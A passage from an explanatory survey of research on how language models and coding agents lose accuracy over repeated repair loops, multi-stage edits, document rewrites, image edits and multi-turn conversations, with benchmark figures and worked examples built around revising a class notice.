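| 1 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 14.4 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 7.1 | 13.3% |

Researchers call this a selection effect, because the easy bugs get fixed first and the harder ones remain. The three rates lie close to an exponential curve with $\lambda \approx 0.45$, well within the range that Adnan and Kuhn report. Someone who fitted their formula to these rates would conclude that the model had lost 59% of its debugging ability in two rounds, although it had lost none. A close exponential fit is therefore not evidence that a model is getting worse.

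Real repair loops show a similar pattern. Arimbur lists how many HumanEval problems each of seven models solved in each round. The models had 229 failures in total at the first attempt. Four rounds of repair fixed 78, 21, 16 and 4 of them, which is 34%, 14%, 12% and 4% of the failures remaining before each round. The rates fall somewhat faster than in the example, but a wider gap between easy and hard bugs would also produce this.

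The models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong answer.

Each prompt in Arimbur's loops contained only the problem, the model's latest program and the latest error message, so a growing conversation can't explain the decline. Getting stuck might explain some of it, because at temperature 0 a model that returns its program unchanged will probably do so again in the next round.

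The clearest evidence for selection comes from experiments without any corrections. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed many independent attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank by a constant factor with each new attempt, as expected if the chance of success stays the same. Averaged over all the problems, it shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with a tiny chance of success stayed unsolved through many attempts. Verma found the same slowdown in code, with about half of the total gain coming within the first two retries for both fresh attempts and repairs. Earlier failures can't affect a fresh attempt, so selection is enough to explain the slowdown among fresh attempts.

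*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) had models including GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 repair code over five passes under their own guidance. Most of the repairs came in the first two passes. After that, the models returned to the same places and made similar changes, and more reasoning didn't help. The paper concludes that the remaining problems were no harder than the others and that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle. The repetition is some evidence for this, but the models may also have fixed the easier problems first and left the harder ones. The conclusion would be stronger if fresh attempts solved the remaining problems about as often as the others.

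The restarts that Adnan and Kuhn tried come closer to such a test. They worked for many models, so those models could solve some of the remaining problems. But this doesn't mean the models had been getting worse each round. İşcan and Verma both found that seeing a failed program lowers success from the first retry onwards, so a restart would help even if this effect never grew.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by taking the bugs still open after four rounds and trying to repair each one many times from three starting points: the full conversation, the latest program in a new conversation, and the original faulty program in a new conversation. If success is equally low from all three, the bugs are hard. If the full conversation does worse than the latest program alone, the conversation is hindering repair. If the latest program does worse than the original, the failed repairs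 have made the program harder to fix.

Such an experiment would need many repetitions. In İşcan's experiment, fresh attempts solved 4, 4, 7 and 11 new cases in successive rounds. The conditions were the same in every round, so the rise must be due to chance, and a fall of the same size could be too.

### Tests and people as correctors

A test suite is easier to work with than a person who gives corrections. Like the word counter, it applies the same standard every time. It also checks all its requirements after each revision, so if a repair breaks something the tests cover, the next report includes it. The software stops as soon as every test passes, whereas the organiser has to decide when the notice is finished.

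But a test suite can't catch violations of requirements that nobody wrote a test for. Of the 488 faulty programs that Jha examined, 212 passed every test a user would normally have and failed only on hidden ones. A repair loop would have accepted all 212. In İşcan's experiment, fresh attempts passed the visible tests in 42 cases, but only 26 of those also passed the hidden tests. The organiser can notice a fault she never thought to specify. She may also explain it better than a test report would, as the programmers who helped GPT-4 did. She could get some of the consistency of a test suite by writing down the price, date, word limit and tone, and checking all four after every revision.

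## Edits that break what already worked

The repair loops in the previous section stopped once every test passed, but people usually keep making new requests. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much of the earlier work survived as models made long series of edits.

### How damage spreads beyond the request

A model that returns a complete document has to copy everything the person didn't ask it to change. Suppose it gets one token in 100,000 wrong (a made-up rate). That would hardly matter for a 150-word notice, but a 5,000-token document would have a 5% chance of a new error in each rewrite and a 63% chance of at least one after 20 rewrites.

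An edit can cause damage even when the model copies everything else perfectly, because requirements depend on each other. Suppose the class moves from Friday 12 March to Saturday 13 March. The model corrects the date at the top but leaves the last line, "See you on Friday!", which is now wrong. Programs contain many more connections of this kind. A user building a drawing program might first ask for a menu that adds a new shape joined to the selected one by an arrow, then ask for arrows that bend when someone drags a shape. The second request changes how arrows work, so it can easily break the menu.

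The model may also check its edit only against the latest complaint. If the user says "too long," the model may count the words without checking that the date is still there. If it does check the rest, it may check the wrong thing, as many of the agents in the next experiment did.

### New requests and failure reports

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a test built from 61 tasks in 34 public software projects. Each task develops one feature in two to eight stages, and every requirement stays in force until the end. After each stage, a program tests the new behaviour, all behaviour requested earlier and whatever the project could do at the start.

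Twelve models attempted every task in three settings. In the first, the user gave all the requirements at once and the agent worked through them in one session. In the second, the user gave the requirements in stages, and the agent had one response for each stage. The third worked like the second, except that if a stage failed its tests, another model described up to two of the problems as a user would see them, such as a blur effect that appears on the canvas but not in the exported picture. The agent could then make up to two corrections per stage before the next request.

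Across all models, 40.3% of runs met every requirement in the first setting, 51.6% in the second and 64.1% in the third. The table shows these completion rates, as percentages, for six of the models. "Recovered" is the percentage of failed stages that passed all their tests within two corrections, and "retained" is the percentage of working requirements that kept working at every later check. Both come from the third setting.

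| Model | All at once | In stages | Stages and failure reports | Recovered | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 16.1 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 12.1 | 98.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 | 24.7 | 71.7 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 13.0 | 81.8 |
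| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 15.4 | 88.6 |

The complete specification did worst, which is surprising because models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues did much better when they got the whole instruction at once. Part of the reason is probably that the agent did less work when it had the complete specification from the start. In FeatureLoop, the agent got another full working session at every stage, and the average run used 6.9 million tokens in the first setting, 12.1 million in the second and 17.8 million in the third. With the full specification and the same number of sessions, an agent might have closed some of the gap.

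The failure reports also explain only part of the rise from 51.6% to 64.1%. The settings used separate runs, and in 119 cases a model failed a task without reports but completed it in the setting that allowed them. In 57 of those 119 successful runs, the agent never received a report, so luck must explain the difference. Luck also had the opposite effect in 28 cases, where a model completed a task without reports but failed it in the setting that allowed them.

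Only 113 of 733 failed stages recovered, which is the 15.4% in the table. The strongest models had near-perfect results with exact corrections on short texts, but the reports in FeatureLoop described symptoms, so the agent still had to find the fault in a large project. These were also all stages that the agent had just failed. The count includes the same fault several times, because an agent that never fixes a fault from stage two also fails every later stage, and each of those failures counts as another missed recovery. Nearly half of the 733 failed stages came from nine TypeScript tasks, where 4% recovered, compared with 26% in the other tasks.

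Agents were better at adding what the user had just asked for. When a request contained information the agent couldn't have had earlier, the first response implemented it in 77.3% of cases. About one in ten of those successful responses left some other requirement unmet. Repairs did so more often, in 19 of the 91 cases where the agent successfully repaired a single requirement. A developer who tests only the behaviour she has just complained about would therefore often think the program was finished when it wasn't.

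### Checking the wrong thing

Feng and colleagues read the records of all 263 runs that failed in the third setting. In 75.3% of them, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a substitute. For example, one agent's test of an internal routine for merging data passed, but the live service was still using the old code.

The researchers also assigned each failed run a main cause, the earliest mistake that explained the outcome. They attributed only 13 of the 263 failed runs to the loss of earlier behaviour. That figure understates the damage because it leaves out 69 runs in which the agent's change stopped the program from building or running. In 65 of those, the final program met none of the requirements, including any that earlier versions had met.

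On the nine tasks that no model completed, the most distinctive problem was inconsistency between parts of the program that should share the same information. It was the main cause of 32.4% of failures on those tasks, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models completed. The "See you on Friday!" mistake is a small example, because each line is fine on its own and the fault appears only when someone compares them.

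### A score that counts the corrections

Two agents can reach the same result with very different amounts of help. Hy3 needed about four failure reports per task and GPT-5.6 Sol fewer than two. FeatureLoop therefore has a second measure, Feedback-Discounted Agent Completion, which lowers the score for each further request or correction. For a task with $n$ stages, the score is:

$$\text{FDAC} = S\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

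$S$ is 1 if the final program meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The weight $q_i$ depends on how stage $i$ went:

- 1 if the first stage works after the first response, or if any stage already works before the user asks for it
- 0.5 if a later stage works as soon as the agent responds to the request
- 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if any stage, including the first, needed one correction, and 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 if it needed two
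- 0 if the stage still fails after two corrections.

A three-stage task with no corrections has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.63. If the second stage needs one correction, its weight falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.46. If the second stage is still failing when its two corrections run out, the score is zero, even if the agent fixes it later and delivers a complete program.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.5%, and the average was 39.2%. These scores understate how well the agents did, because an agent that gets everything right at the first opportunity still scores only 0.71 on a two-stage task. It loses points because the user had to ask for the second stage, which it could avoid only by guessing the request. Feng and colleagues judged that 85 of the 147 later requirements depended on information the agent didn't have yet, and the agents implemented one of those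 85 in advance only once in 956 opportunities. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.1% of the tasks, so its completed tasks averaged about 0.65, close to the highest score it could realistically get.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. A developer who doesn't mind sending a second message would want a smaller penalty than 0.4, while someone who has to test the program by hand after every revision might want a larger one.

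### Small losses across several requirements

Of the 642 requirements that worked at some point and were checked again, 73 (11.4%) later failed. This figure covers everything that happened after a requirement first worked, so it isn't the damage rate $d$ for a single round. A requirement from the first stage of an eight-stage task went through many more edits than one from the first stage of a two-stage task.

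An 88.6% survival rate sounds fairly safe, but a program needs all of its requirements. The average FeatureLoop task ends with about four groups of them. If four working requirements each survive with probability 0.886, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, the probability that all four survive is:

$$0.886^4 \approx 0.62$$

So more than a third of such programs would lose something. The result is 94% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's retention rate and 26% with Grok 4.6's.

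Independence is again a strong assumption. If the four requirements always failed together, all four would survive 88.6% of the time. If they never failed together, the figure would be 54%. The real figure must lie between these, and the records suggest that shared failures are common. In one task, Grok 4.6 fixed the first stage of a chat application after a failure report, then introduced an error while working on the second. The error stayed in the program through the remaining four stages while the agent added user profiles, a status display and themes. The final program met one of six requirements.

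That run alone produced 15 of the 35 regressions the researchers recorded for Grok 4.6. A few very bad runs may therefore explain much of the model's low retention rate. Its exact rank among the models is also uncertain because the rate is based on only 46 requirements.

### Agents that extend their own code

The FeatureLoop agents started from software that people had written. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program from scratch and then have to build on their own early decisions. In one of its 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files. Later versions must also handle JavaScript and C++, find patterns in the structure of the code, fix what they find, and finally support three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite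 when other languages are added.

The problems have 196 such steps in total. At each one, the agent gets the new specification and its own existing code, but not the earlier conversation or any test results. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests for the new requirements at 55 steps, but at only 29 of those did it also pass all the earlier tests. The other 26 may not all be regressions, because some of the earlier tests may never have passed. Either way, the user gets a working new feature in a program that doesn't fully work.

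Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code was getting harder to change. They gave each function $f$ a mass based on its length in lines and its cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the separate paths that a run can take through it:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 Python projects on GitHub.

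Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the human projects. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240, with almost identical code for each of seven options. The paper also reports that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but that comparison is weaker because each of the agents' steps adds a whole feature, while the human steps are saved changes picked at random from a project's history.

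One of the paper's experiments counts against blaming the regressions on this messy code. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which every test passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code did not keep more of the earlier behaviour working over the three to eight steps of these problems. The instructions also made the agent slightly worse at new requirements, which may hide some benefit from the tidier code.

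In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of a request from the state of the code. They gave 13 agents 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. In one condition, the agent built on its own earlier work. In the other, the researchers replaced that work with a correct solution before each round. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0% with its own code and 76.7% with the correct code. Agents could solve 57% of the rounds they had failed with their own code when they started from the correct code.

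The scoring accounts for much of this difference. A run that failed one round stopped and scored zero for all later rounds. An agent with a constant 80% chance of success per round would pass round five only 33% of the time, even without any accumulated damage. The agents did get four attempts with their own code, which offsets some of this. Shen and colleagues measured regressions more directly by labeling the failures. Regressions made up 18.2% of the strongest agents' failures in the later rounds, while most failures came from missing a requirement that was in force.

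### Damage that builds up in a document

In an ordinary chat, both the document and the conversation change each round, so it is hard to tell which one is causing problems. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, removed the conversation. Each edit in their test, DELEGATE-52, starts a fresh session that contains the current files and one instruction, so any damage that accumulates must be in the files.

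The test covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and accounts. The researchers used edits that can be undone so that they could score the results without needing a correct answer for every edit. For example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and in the next session it merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, a program compares the content of the result with that of the original. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but lowers the score if 200 g has become 800 g.

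All 19 models lost content. These are the scores of six of them, where 100 means that the original came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

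A short trial can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The losses slow down as edits accumulate. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same fraction in every pair of edits as in the first pair, it would have scored 56 after 20 edits instead of 71.5. One likely reason is that the easily damaged parts are lost first. GPT-5.4 still kept losing points, and its score was 58.7 after 100 edits.

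Individual documents usually changed in jumps, although the averages make the decline look gradual. At least 80% of each model's total loss came from pairs of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more, while many other pairs returned the document almost intact. Within 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such loss in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 had one in 55%. A few perfect results at the start are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be correct. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot because the document still looks complete.

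Scores fell more for longer documents. With GPT-5.4, the score for a 1,000-token document fell from 97.3 after two edits to 91.4 after 20, while the score for a 10,000-token document fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Unrelated material also lowered scores. The sessions normally included other files on a similar topic, and when Laban and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8.

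The notice is at relatively low risk because it is very short and the organiser's requests are mostly small. DELEGATE-52 deliberately uses demanding edits, and the ones that reorganise a whole document did the most harm. The harm also depends on the kind of document. In Python code, for example, 17 of the 19 models made the 20 edits with almost no loss. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so current models probably do better.

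### Repeated edits to an image

Image editors have the same problem more visibly, because they normally regenerate the whole picture with each edit. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 252 series of ten edits to real photographs. Each edit changed one thing, such as the colour of an object, and each series included one or two objects that no instruction mentioned. After the tenth edit, a judging model rated from 1 to 5 how well everything else had stayed the same. The editor FLUX.2 Klein scored 3.03, and 3.85 after the researchers trained it on series of its own edits.

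They also tried showing the trained editor the original photograph at every step, alongside the latest version. Preservation improved again, to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80 because the editor began to undo earlier edits. In one series, a stool that had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. The original photograph shows what should stay, but also what the person has asked to change. Similarly, an organiser who pastes her first draft back into the chat to recover its tone may also bring back the mistakes she had corrected.

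### Patches and full rewrites

A patch prevents copying errors outside the passage the model replaces. It is also easier to review, since the organiser can read one new sentence instead of comparing two complete notices.

It is less clear how much damage patches would prevent in practice. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which would have allowed small, exact edits. All four did worse with the tools than when they wrote out the documents directly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. But the models often used the tools to write out whole files. GPT-4.1 wrote files in 75% of its edits and relied on code alone in 10%, while GPT-5.4 wrote files in 49% and relied on code alone in 45%. The models also had to read two to five times as much text when they worked with tools. The experiment therefore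 tests a basic agent more than it tests patches.

The pattern of losses suggests that patches would solve only part of the problem. Copying slips should cause many small errors, but most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large ones. Those look more like edits the model carried out wrongly, which would do harm in a patch too. In the bug-fixing loops without tests, single patches broke working programs more often than whole-file rewrites did and led to more cycles.

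Dorfman and colleagues compared several methods, including a rough equivalent of patching for images that restores every pixel an edit changed only slightly. This protected the objects that nobody had mentioned about as well as the special training did, but it left traces of earlier versions when an edit was supposed to change the whole background. The "See you on Friday!" line is the same kind of leftover. A patch suits a local change, such as a new price. When a change affects several passages, someone has to find them all, and for something like tone a rewrite is hard to avoid.

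### What tests and saved versions can protect

Programmers have long dealt with this problem by rerunning old tests after every change. These regression tests check that what already worked still works. Programmers also use version control, usually Git, which saves each version of the files so that anyone can compare two versions or go back to an earlier one.

Tests can detect damage that might otherwise go unnoticed, and version control can then undo it. Together they make it possible to accept a revision only if everything that worked before still works, and otherwise to restore the previous version and try again. Nothing the tests cover can then be permanently lost. The FeatureLoop records suggest that agents don't reliably follow this procedure on their own. In 59 of the 263 failed runs, the agent kept patching a broken program before restoring a version that worked.

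The rule requires extra attempts. In FeatureLoop, 69.1% of first responses to requests with new information met all the requirements so far. If every attempt had that chance of success, the agent would need about 1.4 attempts per request on average. But the chance varies between requests, and the agent might never produce an acceptable revision for the hardest ones. The developer would then lack the new feature, but the old ones would still work. Shen and colleagues recommend regression checks between rounds and suggest that restarting from a clean version may help, but they tested neither.

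A retained test can also check the wrong thing. If an agent writes a test for the internal merging routine, that test will keep passing even when the live service breaks. A useful test has to do what the user does, such as opening the page or running the command. Many requirements, including the plain tone of the notice, have no such test. For these, the organiser can still use the other half of the method by keeping the last good draft and having her word processor mark the differences. A missing date will then show up even if she was only thinking about the length.

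Old tests can also become wrong. Some of the rounds in EvoCode-Bench overturn an earlier requirement, so a test for the old behaviour would reject a correct revision. Among agents in the middle of that ranking, 28.6% of failures involved old behaviour that they should have removed. If the organiser decides that she wants a warmer notice, she has to cross "plain tone" off her list, or she will keep correcting the model for doing what she asked.

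## How earlier answers shape later ones

DELEGATE-52 started a new session for every edit, so the model never saw its earlier replies. In an ordinary chat, those replies stay in the context, including drafts the person rejected. A wrong draft can therefore keep influencing the result after the person has corrected it.

Suppose a pottery class is for people with some experience, but the organiser never said so, and the first draft includes the words "No experience needed". She doesn't comment, because she is thinking about the length. When she later asks for a line on what the £15 covers, the model writes "clay, glazing and a gentle introduction for complete beginners". The model has now based a new sentence on its earlier guess, and nothing in the conversation marks it as a guess.

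### An instruction in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the best-known experiment on this problem, gave models the same instructions either in one message or spread over several. The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of task and, with a model's help, split each into pieces that add one detail at a time. They kept an instruction only if models did nearly as well with all its pieces in one message as with the original, and then checked the pieces by hand.

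The 2025 preprint of the study gives the example of Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds in separate messages that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour and that he wants 60. The fifth and last message mentions the melting. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12. But after the fourth message the problem looks complete and the answer seems to be three hours, so a model that has already given that answer has to abandon it when the fifth message arrives.

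GPT-4o mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, until the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The experiment scored the model's best attempt, so the model had several chances in the long conversation and only one in the short one. The simulated user rarely said that an answer was wrong and normally supplied the next piece instead. It therefore behaved more like an organiser who keeps adding requirements than one who points out mistakes.

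The researchers tested 15 models and ran every conversation ten times. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
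| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction came one piece at a time. This is a relative figure, so a score of 90 would typically fall to about 55. In the control, shown in the middle column, models got all the pieces in one message and kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

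Stronger models lost about as much performance as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest. Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to lower performance. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's score in its bad runs fell from 81 when the instruction came in one message to 38 when it was split across two, and to 19 across eight.

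### Good runs and bad runs

The researchers also asked whether models lose the ability to do these tasks or only do them less reliably. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs and calculated two measures, where $Q_{90}$ and $Q_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$\text{aptitude} = Q_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = Q_{90} - Q_{10}$$

Aptitude is a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by only 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad ones. The researchers conclude that most of the loss is in reliability.

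That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. If a model solves an instruction in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the instruction in only five, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Any number of successes from two to eight gives the same two values. So on these tasks, an ordinary fall in the chance of success will appear almost entirely as unreliability. The result does mean that most of the instructions were still solvable in some runs, so one bad conversation is weak evidence that the model can't write the notice.

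Lowering the temperature didn't eliminate the gap between good and bad runs, because small early differences still compound. With both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when GPT-4o got the full instruction at once.

### Answering too early

In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 31 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the instructions that models answered early may have been harder for other reasons. But answering early also gave models more attempts, which should have raised their scores.

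The answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even correct programs were 27% longer on average when the model wrote them over several turns. The researchers think models build on their earlier attempts without removing the assumptions in them. The notice could grow in the same way. If the model first guesses the class is for beginners and then learns that it isn't, it may add "some experience helpful" and leave "No experience needed" in place.

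A model could avoid guessing by asking a question, but a general hint to do so barely helped. When GPT-4o was told that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Repeating the requirements

If the model had merely lost track of what the user said, a reminder should fix the problem. The researchers tried two kinds of reminder. In one, the user added a final message that said the earlier answers were wrong and listed every piece again. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces along with the new one at every turn. The table gives the average scores over the code, database, software-call and mathematics tasks.

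| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Both reminders raised scores, but not close to the level reached when the model received all the pieces at once. The recap is the more informative test because its last message contains the complete list. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when such a list was the whole conversation and 76.6 when the list came after a conversation full of wrong answers.

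Task difficulty can't explain the whole gap, although the recap was given only in conversations that had failed, which may have involved harder tasks. Out of 100 conversations with one piece per turn, GPT-4o failed about 41, and the recap rescued 17 or 18 of those, or 43%. When it got all the pieces at once in a new conversation, it failed only 9 in 100. Even if all nine of those failures were among the 41, a new conversation would have rescued 32, or 78%. The earlier exchange therefore lowered the success rate, even after the user had said that the answers in it were wrong.

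These models date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, the team tested newer ones, from GPT-5 onward. The drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The 33% is probably an average, despite the "up to" in the headline, because the article compares it with the earlier average. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

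### Errors that lead to more errors

In these conversations the model had wrong answers in its context, but it also had to piece together scattered information. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to piece information together in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

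The researchers scored each answer against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy still declined from turn to turn, which could have been caused by the growing length of the conversation or by the mistakes in it. To separate these two causes, they replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

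The models became less accurate both as the history grew longer and as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Even with a perfect history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Length alone barely affected very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it follows from how models learn, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

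A simple calculation illustrates how the effect could build up. Suppose a model gets a share $e_0$ of its answers wrong when its history is clean, and each percentage point of wrong answers in the history adds $k$ percentage points to its error rate. The error rate $e$ then settles where

$$e = e_0 + k\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{e_0}{1-k}$$

With $e_0 = 2\%$, the model ends up with 4% errors if $k = 0.5$ and 20% if $k = 0.9$. These values are invented, but they show why two models that are equally accurate on their first answer can differ greatly by the tenth.

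The effect occurs only when there are already some mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models in the same range of sizes kept a written counter reliably when each step only added one. Each step of the running total required looking up a number of up to two digits and adding it.

Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning in the running-total task. Qwen3 with thinking switched on was as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one, possibly because its reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. A model revising the notice can less easily ignore its earlier answers, because it has to change the last draft. This may also help explain why reasoning didn't protect o3 and DeepSeek R1 when instructions came in pieces.

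Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar effect with ordinary questions. They planted wrong answers in the conversation, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions, then asked for a solution. On problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy when the wrong answer appeared to be their own and 39% when it came from the user.

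The harm grew with repetition. Three small models lost 10 to 42% after one planted mistake and 24 to 62% after five. On science questions with four options, seven small models tended to repeat the planted answer. After five copies, it made up 65 to 94% of their wrong answers, compared with about a third expected by chance. The researchers picked the planted option at random, so the models weren't simply making mistakes they were already inclined to make.

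The user in this experiment repeated the same question without objecting to the wrong answers. Five identical exchanges look like a pattern to continue, and a clear "that's wrong" should weaken that pattern. The recap test suggests the pattern wouldn't disappear, since GPT-4o still did badly after the user had rejected its earlier answers.

Earlier answers that have nothing wrong with them can also make later ones less varied. Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same open-ended questions 50 times each. For one set of questions, it gave about 49 different answers per question, but only about 8 when the conversation already contained five copies of one earlier answer. If the organiser has seen four similar openings and asks for a fresh one, the next may well be similar too.

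### Taking the model's answers out

If a model's past answers make its later ones worse, one remedy is to hide them from the model. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, answered each of the user's later messages once given the full history and again given each of several shortened versions. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

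One-sentence summaries of the model's past answers worked best. With them, three of the four models wrote answers that were about a quarter shorter than those written with the full history and about as good or better. Keeping only the latest exchange worked about as well. Keeping only the user's messages worked less well, matching the full history on quality for just one model. Without any history, all four models did much worse.

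The past answers mattered most when the user was following up on them. For example, when a user who had asked for references wrote "The second one is not working", the model needed the list to understand the message. But 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own, and for those the past answers made little difference. Some follow-ups contained enough detail for the model to work from the user's messages alone. For GPT-5.2, responses generated without the past answers won roughly 30% of the comparisons on follow-ups.

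The researchers also reran 103 of the mathematics problems that were split across several messages, hiding the model's past answers but keeping all of the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In one failed conversation, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it for several turns, which led to a wrong result. Since the recovery was only partial, the wrong answers probably aren't the whole cause, and combining information from several messages may itself be hard.

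Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers to see how often such carry-over happens in real chats. Claude flagged 14.3% of them. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier answer's content or structure despite a new instruction. In another type, code left over from an earlier answer caused a bug. For example, a user asked for a program based on one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method, but the new program kept a setting that suited only the old one.

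Replacing the past answers with unrelated text of the same length removed all 96 problems of the three main types. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost inevitable for two of the types, because a model can't carry over faulty code or a false fact that is no longer in the conversation. The result is more informative for the third type, ignored instructions. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", which were random filler, so it evidently took text in the assistant's position to be its own.

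For the notice, this suggests keeping all the organiser's messages and the latest draft, but dropping the older drafts. The model would then have fewer rejected versions to copy from, and the organiser could still say "make the second sentence plainer", which would make no sense without the latest draft.

### When stages help

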